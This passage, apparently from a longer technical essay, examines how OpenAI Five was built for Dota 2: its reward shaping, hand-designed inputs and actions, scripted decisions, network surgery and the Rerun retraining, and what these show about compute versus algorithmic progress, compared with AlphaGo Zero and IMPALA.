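One interpretation of this evidence is that more compute could have replaced shaping. The Generals.io results support this interpretation, because the advantage of shaping shrank with more training and the final agent became superhuman without shaping. However, a game of Dota 2 has about 27 times as many decisions as a game of Generals.io, which lasts about 730 turns on average, and each Dota 2 team has five heroes to coordinate. Nobody has shown that the same approach reaches champion level in Dota 2.

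The other interpretation is that human knowledge made the result practical to achieve. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for how much shaping speeds up training to a high level. If training without it took ten times as long, the 180 days would have become about five years on the same hardware. OpenAI might then have run out of money or patience and stopped training an agent that would eventually have succeeded.

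The second interpretation fits OpenAI Five better. Shaping may not have been necessary in principle, but the project as carried out depended on it. The builders supplied their knowledge of which events matter in Dota 2, as well as compute.

The reward function required only modest knowledge of the game, though. It was a short list of numbers that worked fairly well from the beginning, and a team with a few experienced players could probably have written a similar one, because players of a popular game already know what good play looks like. Writing a reward function would be much harder for a problem that nobody has solved, where people may not know which intermediate steps lead to success.

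## Hand-built observations, actions and scripts

OpenAI's programmers used their knowledge of Dota 2 to design the rewards, and also to decide what information the agent received, which actions it could take and which decisions to leave to scripts. These choices didn't change how the PPO update works, but they determined how hard a game the agent had to learn. AlphaGo Zero and IMPALA needed much less work of this kind.

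### The observations

People play Dota 2 by looking at a screen, but OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values from the game's programming interface at every decision. Berner and colleagues count 14,534 numbers (including yes-or-no values) and 1,200 categorical values, such as a unit's type.

Just over half of these values are basic facts about units, with room for 189 units. Each team has places for 5 heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards (objects that reveal part of the map) and a courier that carries items. The other 15 places are for neutral creatures. Every unit has 43 numbers, including its position, speed, attack damage and recent health. Heroes have further entries for abilities, items and temporary effects. When fewer units are visible, zeros fill the empty places.

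The agent received no current information about enemies hidden from its team. When an enemy hero went out of sight, its list of observations kept repeating what was last visible. An earlier version contained some observations that OpenAI labelled "cheating". OpenAI removed them on 18 August 2018, four days before OpenAI Five's first match at The International.

The programmers also wrote scripts to estimate facts that the game doesn't show directly, such as whether an enemy was attacking the hero. Other inputs gave the earliest and latest times at which the monster Roshan could return, and the number of creeps between two heroes. Human players have to work these things out themselves, as would an agent that learned from the screen.

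### The actions

A human player gives a command with the keyboard and mouse, for example by pressing the key for an ability and clicking on a target. OpenAI divided each command into four choices:

- **Primary action:** what to do, such as move, attack, or use a particular ability or item. There are at most 30 options.
- **Delay:** which of the next four frames to act on.
- **Unit:** which of the 189 units to target.
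- **Offset:** one of 81 points on a 9-by-9 grid around the hero or the target.

Together these allow 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Because the choices are separate, the network scores a few hundred options instead of every combination.

Many combinations are impossible or redundant. An attack needs a target unit but no offset, so training ignores the offset whenever the agent attacks. Hand-written filters also remove primary actions that can't currently work, such as when an ability is still recharging or has no valid target nearby. In the two games against OG, an average of 8.1 primary actions remained. When parameters are counted, the average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

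OpenAI adjusted this scheme to make learning easier. Teleporting across the map is much rarer than attacking, so when both used the same output to choose a target, the network learned to aim attacks well but got too little practice at aiming teleports. OpenAI therefore gave teleporting its own output. Other parts of the scheme turned out to be useless. The agent never learned to use the delay, and played better when it always acted on the first frame.

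### The network's layout

The network has the same structure as the list of observations. It first processes each unit, ability and item separately, using the same weights for things of the same kind. For example, allied and enemy abilities share weights, so what the network learns from its own team's use of an ability also applies when an opponent uses it. Small convolutional layers process the map data. The network then pools all the results into one list of numbers and passes it to a 4,096-unit LSTM, whose output determines the action and the value estimate. To choose a target, the network also uses the summaries of individual units it computed at the start.

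Each of the five heroes has a copy of this network with the same parameters, but with its own memory and an input identifying the hero. The copies' other inputs are almost identical because teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see.

The copies also exchange some information directly. Before the LSTM, the network takes the first quarter of each copy's list and replaces each number with the highest value at that position across the five copies. A hero's previous action is one of the few inputs that only its own copy receives, so this step could pass information about that action to its teammates' copies. Irpan argued in 2018 that the agents could infer their teammates' actions from the shared game state anyway. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the exchange was necessary.

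The LSTM would work in any game, but the layers around it depend on Dota 2's units, abilities and items. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, followed the same general pattern, with hand-designed layers for its observations and an LSTM at its centre.

### Decisions left to scripts

OpenAI Five did not learn everything that a human player has to decide. Four parts of the game remained scripted to the end:

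- **Ability order:** as a hero gains levels, it improves its abilities in a fixed order.
- **Item purchases:** each hero buys equipment in a fixed order, and a simple rule keeps it supplied with consumable items for the first part of the game.
- **Item swaps:** a rule keeps roughly the most valuable items in the six slots where a hero can use them.
- **The courier:** a small hand-written program controls the unit that delivers items.

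During training, OpenAI randomly varied the item purchases so that the agent would face opponents with different equipment. It drew the substitutes from items people usually buy for each hero. This was the system's only use of data from human games, so the paper's statement that OpenAI Five trained without any is not quite accurate.

Most of the scripts were left over from the start of the project, when the agent controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gradually gave the agent control of more actions, but this took engineering work and could make training unstable. An agent that tries a new action and does badly may learn never to use it before finding the few situations where it helps. The scripts therefore spared the agent some difficult exploration problems, which more compute alone might not have solved.

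Berner and colleagues believed that the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but they kept the scripts because the agent was already superhuman. They did not report training an agent that made all the scripted decisions itself, so the scripts' contribution is unknown.

### Choosing the heroes

Before a normal game, the teams take turns picking their heroes. OpenAI Five trained only on random line-ups, so OpenAI wrote a separate program for this stage. It used an extra output of the network that predicts the probability of winning. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, few enough to compute a prediction for every one in advance. The program then used minimax search to choose the hero with the best outcome, assuming that the opponents would always make the pick that was worst for OpenAI Five.

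OpenAI Five used search to select heroes but not during play, though OpenAI had said that its agent did no search. In the first game against OG, the agent's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick, and OG's next two picks raised it further. These figures come from a predictor trained on games between copies of the agent, so they may not reflect how well OG could use its heroes.

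Hero selection may have helped OpenAI Five in some matches. In August 2018, it won two games against a team of commentators and former professionals after choosing its own heroes, then lost a third in which the audience helped choose them. But in January 2019, it won two games against the professional team SG Esports in which both sides had the same heroes.

### The missing heroes

Besides limiting the agent to 17 heroes, OpenAI excluded four items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, because the agent's actions were designed for one unit. Earlier versions had more restrictions. In June 2018, for example, both teams had to use the same heroes and could not use invisibility.

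Irpan predicted that month that the main obstacle before The International would be the programming needed to lift such restrictions, not training time. This bottleneck differs from a shortage of compute, but engineers can remove it without a new learning algorithm.

OpenAI trained small-scale agents with different numbers of heroes to find out how much harder a larger pool would make training. With 80 heroes, early training ran at about 0.8 times the speed with 17. Berner and colleagues describe this as 20% slower, although reaching the same level at that speed takes 25% longer. They expected a full-scale agent with the larger pool to reach a similar level with about 20% more training.

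This slowdown is surprisingly small. A pool of 80 heroes allows about 24 million teams of five, compared with 6,188 for a pool of 17, and each hero appears in training only about a fifth as often. The agent must therefore have learned a good deal that applied to several heroes.

However, OpenAI tested all these agents with the same five heroes. Practising with many heroes did little harm to play with those five, but the experiment did not measure how well the agent played the other 75. It also covered only early training. When OpenAI later trained a stronger agent with up to 25 heroes, progress was too slow to reach professional level before the match with OG. The restriction to 17 heroes therefore probably did not hide a fundamental failure of the algorithm, but removing it at champion level could have slowed training by much more than 20%.

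### Whether the contest was fair

OpenAI said it did not use the screen because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing power, and because the project was meant to study strategy rather than vision. OpenAI's Greg Brockman defended the choice in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). He pointed out that people can scroll around the visible map and have a small overview map, and said that OpenAI Five could see only what "a human is allowed to see".

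Critics objected to how the agent got this information. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) separates the fairness of a player's inputs from the fairness of its outputs. For inputs, OpenAI Five received the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on each one. For outputs, it named its target directly, while a person has to combine key presses with imprecise mouse movements. The paper quotes an article in the magazine Motherboard that compared the agent to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Tournaments had disqualified human players for using programmable mice.

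The agent's reaction speed was another concern. Its average reaction time in June 2018 was 82.5 milliseconds, according to The Register. OpenAI later slowed it down. The final agent acted on every fourth frame, and each action took effect one decision later, so it responded to a new event after 5 to 8 frames. At 30 frames a second, that is 167 to 267 milliseconds, averaging 217. Berner and colleagues cite about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests and expect human reactions in a real game to be slower. After the match with OG, Irpan (2019) found the agent's reaction times more believable.

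Even with a similar average reaction time, OpenAI Five still had some advantage over people. A person first has to notice an event, which may happen while they are looking at another part of the map. OpenAI Five checked everything visible to its team 7.5 times a second, and its reaction time didn't depend on how much was happening. All five heroes could also respond to the same event together. According to Canaan and colleagues, the AI researcher Mike Cook, who liked the project overall, noticed in 2018 that the agents interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, although their reaction time was already about 200 milliseconds.

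Precision probably mattered more than the number of actions. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) argued that very fast clicking helps less in Dota 2 than in StarCraft, where each player commands an army. OpenAI Five could not click on the wrong unit, and it received exact distances. But it could aim at only 81 points around a hero or target, which is cruder than using a mouse. It also had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, an ability of the hero Earthshaker, and rated that hero lower than human players do.

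Berner and colleagues acknowledge these differences but don't believe they significantly bias the comparison with people. They report no experiment that could settle the matter, such as a match in which the agent had to move a camera or aim with some error.

AlphaStar provides a rough substitute. Canaan and colleagues report that it beat two professional StarCraft players in private matches when it could observe the whole visible map at once. After DeepMind changed the agent so that it had to move a camera, it lost a public match to one of them. This suggests that the interface matters, but it was one match, and the new agent may have differed in other ways.

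Canaan and colleagues recommended getting results with convenient inputs first and then trying to repeat them with less favourable ones. If researchers always used pixels, progress on game strategy would have to wait for progress in computer vision, and recognising shapes is not what makes an expert player impressive. They also argued that a completely fair contest is impossible, because people and programs also differ in experience, computing power, emotions and common sense. Some of these differences favour people, who know before their first game that fire is dangerous.

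How much the interface simplified learning matters more to the claim about algorithms than whether it was fair to human players. An agent could have an unfair advantage over people and still have learned its strategy with a standard algorithm.

### AlphaGo Zero's domain knowledge

The dispute about interfaces largely does not apply to board games. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and Canaan and colleagues note that a camera and robotic arm would not have made it a better Go player.

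AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list four items that someone would have to replace to train it on another game of the same general type:

- **The rules:** the search depends on them. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves.
- **The scoring:** training uses Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a clear result even for an unfinished game. The usual human scoring systems don't, though DeepMind used Chinese rules for its matches.
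- **The shape of the board:** the input is a 19-by-19 grid, and the network's design suits a grid.
- **The symmetries:** rotating or reflecting a position gives up to eight equivalent versions. DeepMind used them to get more training data and also chose among them at random during the search. The program always views the board from the current player's side, because Go's rules are almost the same for both colours.

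The list contains no advice about good play. All earlier programs had a rule against filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero did not have this rule, so it had to learn from the results of games that filling them in is usually a mistake.

The four items on the list are facts about the game that anyone could find in a rule book, while OpenAI's scripts for buying items and improving abilities encode opinions about how to play well. The list leaves out the search settings that DeepMind tuned for Go, and Gary Marcus would add the tree search. But DeepMind soon showed that the game-specific parts were replaceable. AlphaZero, with a similar network but different inputs and training, beat leading programs in chess and shogi as well as Go. Pawns move in only one direction, so chess lacks Go's symmetries, and the method can't have depended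 on them.

### IMPALA's pixels and reduced controls

IMPALA had the most general inputs of the three systems. On the 3D tasks, Espeholt and colleagues gave it images of 96 by 72 pixels, along with the text of any written instructions. With three colour values per pixel, each image contained about 20,700 numbers, more than OpenAI Five received. But OpenAI Five's numbers already had a meaning, such as a unit's health, while IMPALA had to learn which patterns of pixels were walls, objects or opponents.

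IMPALA's designers simplified its controls on the 3D tasks to nine actions: moving forward or backward, stepping left or right, turning left or right, moving forward while turning in either direction, and firing. IMPALA repeated each action for four frames. The original controls also allow looking up and down, jumping, crouching, and turning at different speeds. Leaving these out made exploration easier but ruled out some behaviour, such as aiming upwards.

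All thirty tasks used the same nine actions, so the designers did not have to build a new interface for each task. On Atari, the agent that learned all 57 games received the last four screen images and chose from the full set of 18 joystick actions. The specialists, each trained on one game, had only the actions that were useful in that game. This small advantage may explain a little of their large lead over the shared agent.

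### What another game would require

The three systems would need very different amounts of work to move to a new game.

| | AlphaGo Zero | OpenAI Five | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Stones on a grid | About 16,000 values chosen for Dota 2 | Images, sometimes with text |
| Actions | All legal moves | Up to 30 commands with three parameters | 9 in 3D tasks, up to 18 on Atari |
| Scripted decisions | None | Abilities, items and courier | None |
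| To rebuild for a new game | Rules, scoring, input format and symmetries | Inputs, actions, filters, outer network layers, scripts and hero selection | Perhaps the set of actions |

A team applying OpenAI Five's approach to another game could keep PPO, the LSTM, self-play and most of the distributed training system. It would have to replace the rewards and nearly everything that connected those parts to Dota 2. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work in any continuous game between two opposing teams, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies of the game could run in parallel. That prediction is about the learning method and assumes that someone builds a suitable interface.

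The interface makes the application specific to Dota 2, but it doesn't make the algorithm non-standard, because programmers have always had to connect general algorithms to particular problems.

But the interface limits what the result proves about PPO. OpenAI showed that PPO could master a version of Dota 2 in which other software had already identified every object, removed many useless actions and taken over several long-term decisions. This leaves open whether PPO could master the game from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. An agent playing that way would have had to learn vision, aiming and strategy together, and it might have needed a better algorithm as well as more compute.

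OpenAI had programmers write an interface instead of paying for many times more hardware to render the game and process the images. This human work replaced compute and made the project affordable.

Learning from images can take special engineering too, as the purpose-built simulator behind the 2026 driving project *Pictura* shows.

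## Model surgery and the Rerun experiment

OpenAI Five trained for ten months while the game and OpenAI's code kept changing. Valve, which makes Dota 2, released new versions with different items, abilities and maps. OpenAI's programmers gradually gave the agent more inputs and actions and enlarged its network from 43 million to 158 million parameters. A trained network normally works only with the inputs, outputs and layer sizes it had during training, so each of these changes would ordinarily have required restarting training.

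OpenAI avoided this with a set of tools it called surgery, which turn a trained network into one of a different shape that plays equally well. Training then continues with the new network. For example, the team moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. Berner and colleagues write that the move would not have been possible without continuing from the previous agent.

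### Adding a unit to a small network

A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The weight into the hidden unit is 3 and the weight out of it is 0.5, so an input of 2 gives the hidden unit a value of 6 and the output a value of 3.

If a programmer adds a second hidden unit with random weights on both sides, the output changes immediately. In a large trained network, many such changes would make the agent play badly and cause large updates that destroy what it has learned. OpenAI instead gave new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero:

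| Hidden unit | Incoming weight | Value | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| New | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The output is still 3, but the new unit can learn. Suppose the correct output is 4, so the error is 1. Training changes an outgoing weight by the step size times the error times the unit's value. With a step size of 0.01, the new outgoing weight rises from 0 to 0.014. From then on the unit affects the output, and its incoming weight starts to change too.

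Setting both the incoming and outgoing weights to zero would also preserve the output, but the new unit would never learn. Its outgoing weight would get no update because the unit's value would be zero, and its incoming weight would get none because the outgoing weight would be zero. Random incoming weights also make new units different from each other, so they can learn different things.

A method for enlarging a network without changing its output already existed. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, widened a layer by copying existing units and dividing their outgoing weights among the copies. In the example, two units with incoming weights of 3 and outgoing weights of 0.25 would contribute 1.5 each, so the output would again be 3. Exact copies would always receive the same updates, so Chen and colleagues added a little noise to make them differ. To deepen a network, they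 inserted layers that at first passed their input on unchanged.

Net2Net tested the widening method on image recognition, starting from a network with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as one trained from scratch, but sooner. The general principle behind surgery had therefore been published and tested before OpenAI Five began training, though OpenAI had to extend it to changes that Net2Net did not cover.

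### Inputs, memory and actions

Adding new inputs is the easiest of these changes. OpenAI set the weights from each new input to zero, so the agent at first behaved as if the input were absent. These weights can be trained without random starting values because the inputs already have different values.

Enlarging the LSTM, the network's memory, was harder. In August 2018, shortly after the defeats at The International, OpenAI doubled it from 2,048 to 4,096 units. This added 113 million parameters, about 98% of the network's total growth. An LSTM's units feed into each other at every time step. According to Berner and colleagues, random weights for the new units would have disturbed the old ones, while zero weights would have left the new units permanently identical. They used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating.

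OpenAI made some changes to the model's outputs by copying parameters, as Net2Net does. *OpenAI Five Benchmark: Results* (OpenAI, 2018) described an agent that often dropped wards in the direction its hero was walking, apparently because one output chose the location for both actions. The team split this output into two copies that started with the same parameters and could then diverge during training.

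A new action can harm an agent even if the surgery works perfectly. When OpenAI first let the network control buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for a price, the network used it worse than the old script had. The agent then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its skill dropped. OpenAI therefore phased in such changes, slowly raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

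After each surgery, OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimiser, Adam, could adjust its running averages of each parameter's gradients to the new network. It also had to convert all the past versions that served as opponents, and to do so carefully, because any damage to them would have been permanent.

The tools could rarely remove anything, so inputs the agent no longer needed stayed in the network, fixed at constant values. One result was the 128 leftover numbers that made the agent slightly worse.

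### The record of surgeries

Berner and colleagues report over twenty surgeries and many failed attempts. Their list of successful surgeries and major changes has only 15 dates, though several dates cover more than one change. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019), a companion paper by members of the team, gives the total as 20 in one place and 18 in another. The totals probably depend on what counts as a single surgery.

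Much of the work was deciding which weights to keep. Raiman and colleagues partly automated this by tracking which inputs each weight handles in the old and new networks, then comparing the results. They tested the method by adding 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played OG. It transferred 98.68% of the parameters, and the faster of its two versions took about 38 seconds. Even so, they concluded that choosing what to keep still requires human labour and expertise.

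OpenAI estimated that surgery had saved 30 months. Training from scratch took about two months, so repeating it after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. At 150 PFLOP/s-days each, the twenty runs would have used 3,000 PFLOP/s-days, about four times OpenAI Five's total. Berner and colleagues call the comparison naive, because without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes.

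### Training again from scratch

The two-month figure comes from Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained after the match with OG. Rerun started from random parameters and used the final game version, network design and training code throughout. It ran from 18 May to 12 July 2019, according to the compute appendix in Berner and colleagues. (Their main text gives 12 June as the end, which contradicts its own statement that the run took two months.)

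Rerun used 150±5 PFLOP/s-days of compute, compared with 770±50 for OpenAI Five by the time of the OG match. But it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI stopped the run at that point, although Rerun was still improving and had not yet reached the last of its planned settings.

Surgery was therefore not necessary to reach this level of skill. Once the environment was finished, a fresh start took less compute and produced a better agent. Judging by the dates, a fresh start might even have been worthwhile before the match against OG. Apart from the April game update, OpenAI made its last listed change on 23 January 2019, 80 days before the match, and Rerun took only 55 days. But in January the team could hardly have known that the design was nearly final, or how well a new run would go.

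Berner and colleagues also argue that they could not have trained an agent like Rerun at the beginning, because the first run provided the final environment and the "lessons learned that led to the final codebase". Over those ten months, the team worked out which inputs and actions to include, how to phase in new ones and which training settings worked. For Rerun, the team needed to change only four settings during training: the learning rate, the entropy bonus, the sharing of rewards and the horizon.

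Rerun trained with an existing algorithm, PPO, and used 150 PFLOP/s-days of compute. A team with only those two things in June 2018 could not have reproduced it, because the rest of the system took months of design work that nobody had yet done. Most of that work was engineering, so Rerun still supports the weaker claim that known algorithms were enough when combined with compute and engineering.

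### The Divine Rapier

Rerun also showed that the order of the changes could affect training. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can then pick it up. OpenAI Five got access to it in November 2018, five months into training, and OpenAI noticed no problem. In Rerun the item was available from the start. As the agents began to use it, their rewards and rating fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment and banned purchases of the item, the rating kept rising.

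Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit, the setting that controls how much teammates share rewards, caused the difference. OpenAI Five was already sharing all its rewards when it got the Rapier, while Rerun began by sharing only 30%. A Rapier that changes hands could make rewards vary so much that the value function becomes unreliable. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not run an experiment that varied team spirit and the Rapier separately.

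OpenAI's programmers started with a simple system and added features as they went. They had not planned the order of these changes as a curriculum, but in this case it happened to help. When the order changed, a person had to find the problem and remove the item.

### Why OpenAI Five levelled off

Surgery seemed to have a drawback that had not appeared in the Net2Net experiments. OpenAI Five eventually stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached. Berner and colleagues don't identify a cause, and with only one run of each kind, we can't separate the effects of surgery from those of other differences, such as the many changes to the training settings.

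Later research suggests one possible cause, plasticity loss, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it to be widespread when the environment changes during training. They studied on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn from the current policy's recent experience. Several remedies from other kinds of training failed, and some were worse than doing nothing.

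In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) devised a test for plasticity loss. They freeze the last layers of a stalled agent's network, then add the output of newly initialised layers and subtract the output of a frozen copy of those new layers. The two new outputs cancel at first, so the agent's behaviour stays the same, but it now has fresh parameters to train. If the agent starts improving again, plasticity loss was probably why it stalled.

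The method doubled the final score in the Atari game Phoenix. It made no difference in Assault, because the agent had stopped improving for lack of exploration. A similar test on OpenAI Five could have shown whether its network was the obstacle, but the method only appeared four years later.

### Growing networks since 2019

Researchers have continued to enlarge networks during reinforcement learning. Nikishin and colleagues switched to a larger network partway through training and matched an agent that had used a large network from the start, saving about 20 hours on one GPU. Fehring, Lindauer and Eimer (2025), in *Growing with Experience*, added layers without changing the policy. Their agents outperformed fixed networks of the same final size by up to 72% on a simulated walking task.

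Surgery still can't convert an agent between two arbitrary designs, which is why Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call it ad hoc in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*. A more flexible approach is to train a new network to imitate the old agent, as OpenAI did when it trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method of this kind for value-learning agents. On ten Atari games, a new agent with a residual network trained this way for 50 million frames nearly matched the same design trained from scratch for 100 million.

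It is hard to tell how common growth is in language-model training. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, describe it as largely absent from production. But *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which reports growing a 120-billion-parameter model from smaller ones, calls growth an "open secret" that leading developers mention only in passing. The training library Megatron Core has a built-in tool for one form of growth, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The tool converts an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The converted model initially produces the same output as the original. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a similar conversion.

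Even large changes can preserve a model's output exactly. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026), a model grew from 253 million to 857 million parameters with no measurable change in output. But Mallik and colleagues found that preservation isn't necessary for good final results. They multiplied the old weights by 0.4, set the new ones to zero and added noise to all of them. On language models this worked better than Net2Net, although the model's output changed at first. Preserving behaviour may matter more for a game-playing agent, because an agent that suddenly plays badly also produces worse training data.

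Mallik and colleagues also found limits to the savings from growing a network. Doubling the number of parameters was the most reliable choice, and beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch worked just as well. The advantage of growing a network also shrank with longer training. OpenAI's LSTM surgery enlarged the network 3.6-fold, and months of training followed. Both facts suggest a smaller advantage, but the findings come from language models and may not apply to Dota 2.

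### Which compute to count

The figures of 150 and 770 PFLOP/s-days cover only network updates, which made up about 30% of OpenAI Five's cost. The GPUs used to choose its moves and the processors that ran the games each accounted for about another 30%, and overhead such as evaluation made up the remaining 10%.

| What is included | PFLOP/s-days for network updates |
|---|---|
| Rerun | 150 |
| OpenAI Five up to the OG match | 770 |
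| OpenAI Five until it was switched off, plus Rerun | About 970 |

These totals exclude the smaller experiments and earlier agents. The known earlier agents used little compute by comparison: OpenAI reported 8 PFLOP/s-days for its one-on-one agent and 11 for its June 2018 team agent. OpenAI's ablations ran for about a week at an eighth of Rerun's scale, or roughly 2.4 PFLOP/s-days each at Rerun's average rate. Dozens of them would together use a substantial fraction of Rerun's compute.

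Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days is a fair estimate of the compute needed by a team that already has OpenAI's code, settings and game interface. Judging whether compute was what researchers lacked in 2018 also requires counting the discarded experiments, because they helped OpenAI find a design that worked.

The difference can be large in modern projects. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI has found a similar pattern at other AI companies, and noted that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost.

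Surgery makes OpenAI Five harder to fit into this division, because much of the experimentation took place inside the final run. That run's 770 PFLOP/s-days include training on old game versions and with settings that the team later abandoned. If OpenAI had restarted after five months instead of modifying the old network, it would have used the same amount of compute in those months, but the official total would have excluded it.

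## How much compute and better methods each contributed

An ingredient can add a little or a lot, whether or not it is new. Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same skill. If an old method needs 100 PFLOP/s-days to reach a certain rating and a new one needs 20, the gain at that rating is 5.

The gain from a better method can change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C). The new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C.

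### What a larger cluster bought

A team can use extra compute to run a larger cluster or to train for longer. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of a larger cluster by training small versions of OpenAI Five with different batch sizes. The batch size is the amount of experience used for each update of the network. To double it, they doubled both the processors that updated the network and the machines that played the games.

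Rerun's batch of 983,000 time steps was eight times the baseline of 123,000. With the larger batch, the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster, so it used about 3.2 times as much compute (8/2.5). The larger batch therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.3, a loss, since it is below 1.

OpenAI accepted this loss to save time. Berner and colleagues estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the small batch, and probably longer, because the speedup seemed to grow as the agents improved. The factor of 3.2 may exaggerate the waste, because the experiment covered only early training and OpenAI did not adjust the learning rate for each batch size.

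With eight learner GPUs instead of one, IMPALA processed a billion frames in 1.3 hours instead of 9.3, about seven times faster. The extra GPUs did not improve its score. Espeholt and colleagues report 49.1% with eight learners and 49.4% with one after the same number of steps. This doesn't rule out that more compute could have raised the score, because both versions learned from the same amount of experience.

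The main evidence that compute made OpenAI Five stronger is that it improved over months of training, but OpenAI also changed the agent during that time. The effect of compute is easier to isolate in small board games.

### Compute and playing strength in board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Between random and perfect play, the strongest agent at each amount of training compute gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Each step up in board size took about seven times as much compute to reach perfect play.

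Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar study of Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. They found that playing strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55, which means about 220 Elo points for ten times as much compute. The Elo formula turns these rates into the following chances of winning against an opponent with less training compute:

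| | Elo points per tenfold compute | Wins with twice the compute | Wins with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |

Jones rounds the 70% to two-thirds and compares it with a simple lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins this lottery two-thirds of the time. Training in Hex may amount to collecting strategies and playing the best one found, though Jones admits that the match may be a coincidence.

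The same algorithm gained more than twice as many Elo points from extra compute in Hex as in the other two games. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The games differ, and Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width.

These rates can roughly convert a gain in playing strength into a gain in compute. For example, residual networks added over 600 Elo points when DeepMind compared network designs for AlphaGo Zero. Gaining 600 points takes about 16 times as much compute at the Hex rate, and about 530 times as much at the rate for Connect Four and Pentago. Neither rate comes from full-size Go, so neither number is an estimate for AlphaGo Zero. But the gap between them shows that an Elo gain is a poor guide to compute unless someone has measured the rate in the same game.

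A program's strength also depends on how its training compute is divided between network size and training steps. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, the best network had about four times as many parameters for every tenfold increase in training compute. If the same rule applied to Go, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small. DeepMind could then have built stronger programs with the same compute by training larger networks for fewer steps. DeepMind's training curves are nearly flat for a long stretch at the end, which is consistent with the networks being too small.

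There are good reasons to doubt that the rule carries over. Neumann and Gros used small fully connected networks instead of residual ones, and Go has a much larger board and more possible moves. A smaller network also leaves time for more search before each move.

Jones also measured how far training can replace search during play. On the 9-by-9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, for example examining 30 positions per move instead of 450. This is another reason to be careful with David Silver's argument that AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs in a match. If a similar trade-off holds in Go, four TPUs were enough partly because AlphaGo Zero had been trained with so much compute.

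### Later versions of the same systems

Researchers can measure the contribution of better methods by comparing how much compute an early system and a later one needed to reach the same level. Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, did this for several AI systems in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They estimated that AlphaZero needed an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's compute to match it at Go, and that Rerun needed a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute to match it.

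The figure for Go combines two estimates. AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

Part of this saving comes from AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move in training, compared with 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero. That alone would roughly halve the compute per move. Hernandez and Brown don't specify which of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs they used. Judging by the number of games and the depth of the network, the longer run needed roughly twelve times as much compute as the shorter one, so the choice could change the result a great deal.

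For Dota 2, the calculation is 770/150, or about 5. The reduction came from better settings and a finished environment, not a new update rule, since Rerun also used PPO. Hernandez and Brown attribute some of OpenAI Five's extra compute to changes in the game, which Valve updated about every two weeks. Crediting the whole fivefold gain to better methods therefore overstates what the team had learned about training, although the figure fairly describes how much less compute a second attempt needed.

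### KataGo's improvements one by one

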